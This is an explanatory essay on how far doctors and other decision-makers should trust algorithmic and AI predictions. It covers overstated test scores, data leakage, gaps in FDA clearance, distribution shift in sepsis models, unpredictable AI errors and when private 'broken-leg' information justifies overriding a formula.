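A developer can overstate a tool's accuracy without being dishonest. Suppose she builds 20 versions of a tool, each right 70 percent of the time, and tests them all on the same 200 past cases. Chance typically moves each version's score about 3 points up or down. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 76 percent on average. She sells that version and quotes its score, but it will be right only 70 percent of the time on new patients. A doctor who is right 75 percent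 of the time would think the tool is slightly more accurate than she is, although it is 5 points less accurate. With 2,000 test cases, the best score would overstate accuracy by only about 2 points.

Testing the winner once on fresh cases removes the excess. But if the developer doesn't like the result, adjusts the tool and runs the same test again, those cases are no longer fresh.

Data leakage can inflate the score much more. It occurs when a model has access, during development or testing, to information it wouldn't have in real use. For instance, if scans of the same patient are in both the training and the test data, the model may partly recognize patients instead of diagnosing them. An input may also be a consequence of the outcome, as when a model "predicts" an infection from the drug that treats it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan,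 2022) collected 20 reviews of research that used machine learning (algorithms that learn patterns from data). The reviews covered 17 fields and found errors affecting 329 papers. All 62 papers in a radiology review had problems, compared with 11 of 58 in a software engineering review.

Those counts come from reviewers who went looking for errors, so they don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole, and they cover scientific papers from before mid-2022, not products in use. The difficulty of seeing the errors is a bigger concern for buyers. Kapoor and Narayanan tried to reproduce papers on predicting civil wars, a field in which complex models supposedly outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Every paper claiming this advantage failed to reproduce because of leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively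 better than logistic regression. Even specialists could not have found the errors just by reading the papers, so a doctor won't find leakage by reading a sales brochure.

An accurate test can also overstate how well a tool works in practice if it measures an easier task than the one its users need done. In the 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model, the AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 counts each hospital visit once. The researchers also scored every individual prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours, which is closer to what a nurse wants to know when an alert appears. On that measure, the range was 0.75 to 0.86.

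Finally, people use a tool in places that differ from the one where its developer tested it. This is a form of distribution shift, in which new cases differ from those the algorithm's record is based on, and even a difference that looks harmless can matter. In the 2021 Michigan study, 12 percent of the patients the first sepsis model flagged had sepsis. In a later study at the same university, with the same threshold and almost the same AUROC, 8 percent did. Sepsis was rarer among the later patients, at 4.9 percent of hospitalizations against 6.6 percent, which alone would have lowered the figure to about 9 percent. Across nine hospitals in one network, Patel and colleagues list AUROCs for the first model from 0.54, little better than chance, to 0.72.

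### What a regulator's clearance adds

If neither the seller's figures nor a published paper settles the matter, a doctor might look to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, including many that use AI. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device may have reached the market the same way, with little testing on patients. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyzes deposits in the heart's arteries, points out that this clearance doesn't certify any clinical benefit.

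Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, or 2.5 percent. In 28 of these trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Three measured something patients would notice, such as survival or the ability to function. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

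This count probably misses some trials, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summary pages and wouldn't find a trial that the manufacturer didn't mention there. Patient outcomes are also a demanding standard. A doctor deciding how much weight to give a program that measures tumor size needs to know how accurate the measurements are, and she would learn little about that from a survival trial. But accuracy tests have gaps too. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined what manufacturers submitted to the FDA and concluded that these gaps make it necessary for clinicians to oversee the devices.

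Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which only 6 percent had been recalled (withdrawn or corrected), nearly half of them within a year of clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether manufacturers are more likely to recall devices that lack clinical validation. A low recall rate is only mildly reassuring, because hospitals seldom hear about the cases a device missed. Most of these devices therefore have no public evidence of failure and little evidence of benefit, so a doctor should still expect them to perform about as well as similar tools have.

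### Who has to prove what

Algorithms also predict who will commit a crime, drop out of school or do well in a job, often without any equivalent of FDA clearance. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and make decisions about them on that basis. One example is COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and identified recurring flaws that, they argue, cancel the claimed benefits and are hard to fix by technical means. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. *AI cannot predict the future*, a summary of their work, offers 27 questions that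 activists can use to challenge a system and developers can use to check their own.

This fits the two-type example as a rule about the burden of proof, because the developer knows how the system was built and can test it cheaply, while the defendant can do neither. As a claim about accuracy, it is harder to reconcile with the studies that Meehl and Grove collected, in which formulas predicted human behavior somewhat better than experts did. But researchers had compared those formulas with human judges, and a commercial system may not have been tested that way. Accurate predictions would not fix some of the flaws, such as a mismatch between what the system predicts and what the court cares about, so a developer could pass every accuracy test and still not meet the standard that Wang and colleagues set.

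### Testing the doctor as well

Human judgment is rarely validated either. Woods (2022), a law professor, describes forms of bias against machines on the roads and in courthouses, hospitals and the military. He argues that this bias is harmful and will become more so as machines improve. His argument is a good reply to anyone who demands that a tool be tested but not the person it would replace.

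In the two-type example, the doctor was sure that she was right 75 percent of the time, so it made sense to drop the tool when its expected accuracy after its first error was 71 percent. If she is really right only 70 percent of the time, dropping it is a mistake. Participants in the 2015 experiments overrated their own forecasts by far more than 5 points. A doctor may judge her own accuracy better than they did, but she seldom hears about the cases she missed, so she should doubt her own accuracy as much as she doubts the seller's figure.

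The best remedy for both kinds of doubt is a test on local cases. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, recording its predictions without showing them to staff, and then compare the predictions with what happened. If the hospital in the example tests the tool on 50 cases and it gets 42 right, the odds that the tool is good rise from even to about 89 to 1. Even a doctor who started out thinking that only one tool in five was good should then be 96 percent sure of this one. A score of 38 would be almost neutral evidence, and a lower score would count against the tool.

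Finding 50 sepsis cases would take about 700 hospitalizations, which a hospital the size of the one in the 2021 Michigan study would have in about six days at that study's admission rate. A real evaluation needs more cases, partly because a model's accuracy may differ between wards. The hospital also needs the results to choose an alert threshold. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases with Epic's second model, one of the four health systems had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37.

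Testing tools also leads to more correct decisions than distrusting all of them. If half of the tools on the market are right 85 percent of the time and half 65 percent, and a doctor alone is right 75 percent of the time, then she will be right 75 percent of the time whether she rejects every tool or accepts every tool. A hospital that tests the tools, keeps the good ones and otherwise relies on its doctors' judgment gets close to 80 percent. A doctor who distrusts every tool gives up those nearly 5 points. She also rejects Epic's deterioration score, which performed as advertised in independent tests on more than half a million hospital stays, along with the sepsis model, which didn't. Blanket distrust also gives developers less reason to pay for trials, since users who distrust tested and untested tools alike won't reward them for it.

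A doctor can't usually run such a test herself, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without checking them internally. If her hospital has tested the tool and shown her a good result, and she still treats it as unproven, she is making the error that the critics of aversion describe. If the hospital hasn't tested it, the second half of premise 1 fails, and it is unfair to call her irrational for waiting to see how the tool does.

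## Errors people cannot foresee, and cases unlike the past

A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients and gets a good result has strong evidence for premise 1. It needs more evidence for premise 2, that the accuracy carries over to the case at hand, because the test measures only how often the tool is right on the mix of cases it included. Under distribution shift, new cases differ from those in the test. The new patients may be of a different kind, or of the same kinds in different proportions, or the same facts about a patient may no longer go with the same outcomes.

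Suppose the cardiologist's formula is right for 95 percent of patients over sixty and 65 percent of patients under forty, while she is right for 85 percent of both. Her hospital tests it on 900 older patients and 100 younger ones, and it scores 92 percent. She then moves to a clinic where half the patients are young. The same formula is right for 80 percent of patients there, which is below her own accuracy. In both places she should follow it for older patients and trust herself for younger ones, but she can't learn that from the 92 percent score.

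A large test may not help if it includes few young patients. If only 10 of the 1,000 test patients had been young, the formula would have scored almost 95 percent overall and got six or seven of the young ones right. A formula that was right for 85 percent of young patients would also get seven or fewer out of ten right about 18 percent of the time, so the hospital could hardly tell the two formulas apart.

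Often the doctor knows that her patient is unusual but has no figures for people like him. Suppose a tool is right 90 percent of the time on familiar cases and 50 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones, while she is right 75 percent of the time on both. She should follow the tool if she thinks the chance that this case is familiar is above 62.5 percent. Under this rule, a vague feeling that every patient is unique doesn't justify overriding the tool, but learning that the developers tested it only on patients twice his age might. She should also ask whether the case is unfamiliar to her, since a cardiologist who has treated few thirty-year-olds may also be less accurate with them.

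An algorithm's accuracy can vary widely between places. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the AUROC of the first Epic sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. A doctor at the hospital where the model was least accurate would have been right to ignore it, even after reading a favorable report from the hospital where it was most accurate.

### Strange, unpredictable and severe errors

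Tools make mistakes even on familiar cases, and many people distrust machines because of the kind of mistakes they make. They may mean that machines fail at things people find easy, that nobody can predict when a machine will fail, or that its failures do more damage. Each of these can be true without the others. A sorting machine that misjudges every small round object fails where a child wouldn't, but its operator soon learns when to step in. Good weather forecasts sometimes fail on days nobody could have picked out in advance, and few people find that strange. Either kind of failure can be disastrous or trivial, depending on what people use the machine for.

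Unpredictable errors make a machine less valuable, but they don't by themselves justify overriding it. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time overall, and a person is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of case. If all the AI's errors fall in one fifth of the cases, it is right half the time on that fifth and always right on the rest. If the person can recognize that fifth, she should decide those cases herself, and together they will be right 80 + 15 = 95 percent of the time. If she can't recognize any group of cases where the AI is less accurate than she is, her best policy is to follow it every time, which gives 90 percent. Overriding it in a random fifth of cases would give 87 percent.

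She also gains nothing by taking over a group of cases just because it contains more than its share of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 100 cases. If the suspicious fifth contains 5 of them, the AI is right on 15 of those 20 cases, as many as she would get right. Taking over the group is worthwhile only if it contains more than half of the AI's errors. Someone who has noticed that the AI "sometimes gets these wrong" may have found a real pattern that is too weak to act on. As before, if her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she should override it whenever she is more than 90 percent sure of her own answer.

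Overriding a machine that makes fewer errors than a person can be justified if the machine's errors are more severe. Suppose that in 100 cases a machine makes one error that does 50 units of harm, and a person makes five errors that do 5 units each. The machine does 50 units of harm and the person does 25, so someone who must choose one of them for all 100 cases should choose the person. The machine would be the better choice if its one error did less than 25 units of harm.

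If she can also foresee where the severe error might occur, she can do much better than either. Suppose it always falls within a particular tenth of the cases, which she can recognize, and her own errors are spread evenly. Taking over that tenth reduces the expected cost for all 100 cases to 2.5.

### What people believe about machine errors

Many people believe that machines make fewer but worse mistakes than humans. Escoe, Vanbergen and Irmak (2022), in *To Err is (Not) Human*, showed participants two line graphs of a surgeon's errors. One graph showed more errors, most of them minor, while the other showed fewer errors, with major ones about as common as minor ones. Most participants thought the second graph better represented a robot surgeon, and most made the same choice for a driverless car.

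This belief seems to affect what people choose. In another experiment, participants imagined going to an emergency room. Those who needed an appendix operation, where severe errors were possible, preferred a human to an AI, while those who needed an X-ray, where only minor errors were possible, had no significant preference. An operation differs from an X-ray in many other ways, so severity may not be the whole explanation. In a further experiment, participants imagined a package delivery, and they were more averse to AI when the package was expensive.

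If robot surgeons do make worse mistakes than human surgeons, refusing one may be rational even for someone who accepts that it makes fewer mistakes overall. The experiments by Escoe and colleagues measured what people believe, so they can't show whether robot surgeons' mistakes are worse. That has to be checked separately for each machine, because computation doesn't inherently make large errors as common as small ones.

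People may also be too optimistic about how often machines err. In a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany (*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction*, 2021), most respondents underestimated how many errors algorithms make when predicting loan defaults, repeat offending, a job applicant's suitability and health behavior. Someone who underestimates how often an algorithm errs but overestimates the damage from each error could trust it too much or too little.

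### Learning where a machine fails

People can sometimes learn when to step in. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied an AI's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In their game, online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

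Workers could not judge the objects on their own, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. One worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to reject those too, made another mistake on a small red circle, and finally realized that color didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

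Workers earned more when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when two were needed, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can lead to different results when people work with them.

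The researchers also made the errors less regular. When Marvin was wrong about only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fit the pattern, and never about the others, workers still improved with practice. When it was wrong about 85 percent of the objects that fit the pattern and 15 percent of those that didn't, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near 50 percent.

The payoffs may account for part of this failure. When Marvin never erred outside the pattern, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents. With a 15 percent error rate, accepting it earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers lost little by rejecting good advice. Accepting advice also sometimes lost them 16 cents, which may have led them to conclude that they had the wrong pattern.

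The game was also easier than most work. Workers saw the result every round, while a doctor learns the result only for the lesions she biopsies. In a clinic, with delayed results and dozens of features, a doctor would probably find even a regular pattern hard to spot. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which probably also removed some slow learners.

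### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

When people have seen too few cases to find a machine's pattern of errors, a natural guess is that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the machine. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this guess human projection and tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. On average, the adults answered 67 percent of the problems correctly, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 answered 82 percent correctly. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, including problems that about nine in ten adults solved.

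In one experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved various problems, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, very close to its real accuracy. However, participants estimated about 90 percent on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, although its accuracy was about the same on both. They expected it to beat the average person at every level of difficulty, but it did worse on the easiest problems. Projecting human difficulty onto ChatGPT therefore made people trust it too much on problems they could easily have solved themselves.

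Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem. Participants lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. The regression results imply that estimates differed by about 5 points between the two failures and about 13 points between the two successes. For a human test-taker, the gaps were about 11 and 16 points, so people seem to judge a machine only partly by what humans find difficult.

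This inference makes sense for people, because someone who can't do an easy sum probably can't do a hard one. For ChatGPT, failing an easy problem was no worse a sign than failing a hard one, but participants didn't know this and had seen too few of its answers to work it out. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. They argue that starting from how people perform may be entirely rational for someone who knows little about an AI, and that judging it task by task without that starting point could take much longer.

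Someone who keeps projecting after seeing many results has less of an excuse. In a further experiment, participants repeatedly assigned problems to an AI or a randomly chosen person, and saw whether their choice got the answer right. There were 30 easier problems, which people solved 78 percent of the time, and 30 harder ones, which they solved 23 percent of the time. The AI solved 66 percent of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind:

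| Who solves the problems | Expected number right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People solve the easier ones, AI the harder ones | 14.4 |
| AI solves all of them | 13.2 |
| People solve all of them | 10.1 |
| AI solves the easier ones, people the harder ones | 8.9 |

Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on the best arrangement. When she sees the AI beat people on hard problems, she concludes that it is more able and must beat them on easy ones too. The researchers called the AI Morgan and gave it a humanlike logo for half of the 117 participants, and described it as a black box to the rest. With Morgan, 34 percent of participants gave the AI every problem and 55 percent chose the best arrangement. With the black box, the figures were 15 and 73 percent.

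There is stronger evidence that a plainer description reduces overuse than that it leads to the best choice. In an earlier and larger sample, people given the plainer description were less likely to give every problem to the black box, but no more likely to choose the best arrangement. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of those participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they repeated the experiment and told participants which problems came from grade school and which from high school.

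### Mistakes no person would make

A machine's mistake can also seem strange because no sensible person would have misunderstood the question that way. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asked and gives its answer, which people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives good advice on a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on brands of baby food.

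The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half the parents saw mistakes that a reasonable person might have made, and the other half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated equally useless. Beliefs about Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent further after the strange mistakes than after the others. Of the parents who saw the strange mistakes, 39 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to a list of parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3 percent of those who saw the strange mistakes (about 6 people) had used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 percent of the others (about 15).

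Users rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful, which suggests that its strange mistakes were not a sign of generally poor matching. Strange mistakes are also often safer than wrong answers that look right, which are more likely to mislead. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food knows at once to look elsewhere. If the parents were worried about acting on bad advice, they had more reason to fear an AI whose mistakes looked reasonable.

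People also generalize from one machine's failure to other machines. Across 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found that people generalize more broadly from an algorithm's failure in a government service than from a human's. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* found the same pattern in opinions of other AI systems, and it suggests that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its errors.

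Whether it is reasonable to distrust other systems after one fails depends on what they have in common. If one benefits office's software wrongly rejects a claim, an office with the same software will reject an identical claim, while a clerk's mistake reveals little about a clerk in another town. Software from another developer, built on other data, may not have the same fault. A person who doesn't know which offices share software can reasonably be somewhat suspicious of all of them, though less so of systems that do a different job.

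### Whether better language models are easier to foresee

Errors are harder to foresee with large language models because people use a single system for so many tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) discusses the "jagged technological frontier", a term Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced in 2023, and explains that GPT-4 does well at some tasks and poorly at others that seem similar. It also cites the same team's finding that highly trained consultants were less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its competence. A user of such a system creates the distribution shift herself when she moves from questions it handles well to questions it doesn't.

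Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give an example with two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. After briefly testing both, a user might give the first only arithmetic and the second all her mathematics. If she has 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets all 100 of its questions right, and the second gets 200 of its 300 right. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it gives her 100 wrong answers along with the 100 extra right ones. She is therefore worse off using it if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

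To see how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's minds about the other. A program trained to predict the judgments estimated a 46 percent chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

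Some of the models' failures would surprise most people. Llama-2 70B, the largest of Meta's models in the study, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then got a sum wrong. It also correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a soccer match, but failed on a nearly identical question. In both cases, seeing the first answer made participants more confident that the model would get the second question right.

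The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's estimated confidence in each model matched whether its answers were right. A score of 1 would mean complete confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. They repeated the scoring for users who would rely on a model only above a certain level of confidence. For a user who requires 99 percent confidence, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one.

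| Model | Score if the user demands 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and the worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But with the 99-to-1 weighting, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Nearly all the weight is then on wrong answers, so a score of 0.38 means that people would have given the models roughly a 60 percent chance of being right on questions the models went on to get wrong. People were bad at foreseeing every model's errors, and GPT-4's were at best slightly harder to foresee than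 the others'.

Making fewer errors also does not in itself raise a model's score, because the score is a share of the best score attainable with that model's answers. Suppose one model gets 150 of 1,000 questions wrong and another gets 500 wrong, and users accept 64 percent of the first model's wrong answers and 60 percent of the second's. The first would score worse at the 99 percent level, but its users would accept 96 wrong answers, while the second model's users would accept 300. A user who would ask both models the same questions should still prefer the more accurate one. She could be worse off with it only if its successes led her to ask it much harder or riskier questions.

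These results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved greatly since. Dreyfuss and Raux wrote in February 2025 that the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI persisted in the best models of the time, but their own data came from ChatGPT-3.5. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. A current model may no longer fail on a fifth of easy school problems, but its remaining errors may still be hard to foresee.

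An AI's errors probably become harder to foresee as its accuracy rises. If a person needs to see three errors before she notices a pattern, she will need about 30 cases when the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and about 150 when it is right 98 percent of the time. Developers also replace models often, and Bansal and colleagues report from earlier work that a more accurate replacement can make the person and the AI do worse together if it errs in new places. Suppose the AI whose errors all fell in a recognizable fifth of cases is replaced by one that is right 93 percent of the time, with errors spread evenly. The person was right 95 percent of the time with the old model. With the new one she can reach only 93 percent, by always following it. If nobody tells her about the change and she keeps deciding the same fifth of cases herself, she will be right 89.4 percent of the time.

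If all errors are equally harmful, foreseeing an AI's errors becomes less valuable as they become rarer. A person who could pick out every error in advance and correct three quarters of them would add 7.5 percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, but only 1.5 points if the AI is right 98 percent of the time. But if each of the second AI's 2 errors in 100 does five times as much harm as each of the first AI's 10, the total harm is the same, and she has just as much reason to find out where the errors occur.

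## Facts the algorithm does not know: the broken-leg problem

A cardiologist may know that her formula comes from data on patients twice her patient's age. That gives her a reason to doubt its answer but doesn't tell her the right one. Premise 3 is about knowledge that helps her find the right answer, because it is a fact about this particular case that the algorithm lacks and that changes the prediction. Such facts are her private information.

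Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight at 90 percent. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with 90 percent, even if the formula has an excellent record. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare for its builders to have included them. Psychologists now use "broken-leg case" for any case in which a rare, decisive fact outside the formula makes its prediction wrong.

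A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula. Anyone can confirm it, and it keeps nearly everybody at home, however much they like films. Dawes, Faust and Meehl agreed in their 1989 paper that a clinician who spots such a fact should drop the formula. But in the studies they looked at where clinicians saw a formula's result and could override it, the clinicians usually did worse than if they had always followed it. The clinicians found too many exceptions, so more of their overrides were wrong than right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought clinicians who overrode more sparingly might beat the formula, but said researchers had not yet studied this adequately.

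### When an override pays

Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question and is right in 80 percent of ordinary cases. In true exceptions, where the formula omits a decisive fact, it is right only 10 percent of the time. Overriding it means choosing the other answer, so an override is right whenever the formula is wrong, which is in 20 percent of ordinary cases and 90 percent of true exceptions.

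Let s be the share of true exceptions among the cases that strike the person as exceptions. Overriding all of those cases beats following the formula if

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) > 0.1s + 0.8(1 − s)

which simplifies to 0.8s > 0.6(1 − s), or s > 0.43. If the formula's accuracy is a in ordinary cases and e in exceptions, the threshold is (2a − 1) / (2(a − e)).

Whether a person clears this threshold depends mostly on how often she mistakes an ordinary case for an exception, because most cases are ordinary. Suppose that 2 percent of cases are true exceptions and that she spots 90 percent of them. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases, of which the formula alone gets 786 right.

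| | She misreads 5% of ordinary cases | She misreads 1% of ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|
| True exceptions she overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Ordinary cases she overrides | 49 | 10 |
| Share of overrides that are true exceptions | 27% | 65% |
| Correct predictions in total | 771 | 795 |

Someone who mistakes only one ordinary case in twenty for an exception has good judgment by most standards, but she still does worse than if she had always followed the formula. She breaks even at a false-alarm rate of about 2.4 percent. Even if she caught all 20 exceptions and raised no false alarms, she would get 802 cases right, an improvement of only 1.6 percentage points.

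If a mistake in a true exception does ten times as much harm as a mistake in an ordinary case, the threshold falls from 43 to 7 percent. The person with the 5 percent false-alarm rate should then override the formula, even though most of her overrides will be mistakes.

When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person can check her overrides more simply. An override and the formula can't both be right, so overriding helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. As long as she learns the outcomes, she can record each override and count how many were right, without knowing which cases were true exceptions. At the 1 percent false-alarm rate, she would make only about 28 overrides in 1,000 cases, so a reliable count would take a long time.

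### What counts as a broken leg

People override formulas for many reasons that feel like knowing about a broken leg. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which doctors can use when a patient arrives at an emergency department with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. The score combines nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure, blood hemoglobin level and whether the patient has fainted. It runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Suppose a patient scores 1, but the doctor wants to admit him anyway.

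The doctor may have learned from talking to the patient that he takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves them out, and his record may not mention them if he has seldom seen a doctor. This is private information, but it is weaker than a broken leg because it raises his risk without settling whether to admit him. That decision depends on how much the drugs raise his risk and how bad it would be to wrongly send him home.

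She may instead be worried about his fast pulse, but the score already includes it. Suppose that a fast pulse triples the odds of a serious bleed and that his risk is 2 percent with the pulse included, which is odds of 1 to 49. If she triples the odds again, she will put his risk at almost 6 percent. She is right to be concerned about the pulse, but it is a bad reason to depart from the score. An extraordinarily fast pulse is an exception, because the score records only whether a pulse is fast, not how fast.

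Economists call failing to allow for this kind of overlap correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the value of an AI's advice depends on how much information it adds to what the person already has. A person who treats her opinion and the AI's as independent, when both draw on the same facts, becomes too sure when they agree. When they disagree, she may treat her reading of the shared facts as information the AI lacks.

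Radiologists seem to have trouble combining what they know with an algorithm's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. According to the paper's original abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the correlation between the two. The abstract concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it would be best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

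The doctor may also just feel that the patient doesn't look right. Her hunch may reflect something real that she noticed but hasn't put into words, such as his color or the way he answers questions, or it may be noise. Alur and colleagues mention a study by Eren and Mocan, which found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Those judges probably thought they were responding to the defendant. Nobody else can check what a hunch is based on, so the only evidence for it is how the doctor's earlier hunches turned out.

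Finally, she may think that the score gives fainting too few points. She is then using the same facts as the score but combining them differently, and formulas combined facts better than people did in the comparisons Meehl and Grove collected. She could still be right, but then the score gives too few points to every patient who has fainted, and the hospital can check this against old records and change the points. If she overrides the score one patient at a time, she helps only her own patients, and only when she remembers to. Her case is stronger if her patients differ from those researchers used to build the score, but that is a doubt about premise 2.

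A rough test for each of these reasons is whether the doctor could add it to the score as a new input. If she could, she may have private information, but if the score already includes it, she probably doesn't.

### Giving the person the same weight every time

Private information need not be rare. For nearly every product, a clothing buyer might know some small thing that isn't in the sales database, such as how the product looks next to this year's fashions. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) looked for this kind of knowledge in five business forecasting situations. They separated the managers' intuition from the rest of their forecasts, then tested how well a combination of model and manager predicted.

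The mixture of the model and the manager beat either one alone in all five situations. On average, it explained 0.09 more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. That is a 16 percent improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a simple rule that weights the model and the manager equally.

Blattberg and Hoch's result is consistent with Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 review. The clinicians in that review chose for themselves when to depart from the formula, and they chose badly. Blattberg and Hoch combined the managers' forecasts with the model's by applying a rule to every case, so the managers had no chance to depart from the model when they shouldn't. The study is good evidence that managers know things a simple model doesn't, but not that they would do as well if given the model's forecast and told to use their judgment.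 It also dates from a time when company databases recorded much less than they do now.

An even split makes sense if nobody can tell which forecasts contain private information. Often the person can tell, and then a fixed weight wastes what she knows. The shop manager's formula predicts sales of 140 for each of two coats. Her first forecast for each is 100, because she uses the sales history less skillfully than the formula does. She knows nothing special about the first coat, but she knows that a film star has just worn the second, which will add 60 sales, so she raises her forecast for it to 160. The best forecasts are 140 for the first coat and 200 for the second.

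| | First coat | Second coat |
|---|---|---|
| Formula's forecast | 140 | 140 |
| Manager's forecast | 100 | 160 |
| Half of each | 120 | 150 |
| Formula plus her private information | 140 | 200 |

Splitting the difference makes the first forecast 20 too low, because she should have left the formula alone, and the second 50 too low, because she should have departed from it by much more. No weight between 0 and 1 could produce 200, since the two forecasts being averaged are both below it. The weighting formula for advice gives the best answer to someone who knows only the two numbers and how accurate each forecaster tends to be. Someone who knows why the numbers differ can do better by adjusting the forecasting formula's number for the one thing it omits.

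People tend to give an algorithm's predictions much the same weight whether or not they have valuable private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call this naïve advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. They tended to follow the algorithm too closely when they knew something important and too loosely when they didn't, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

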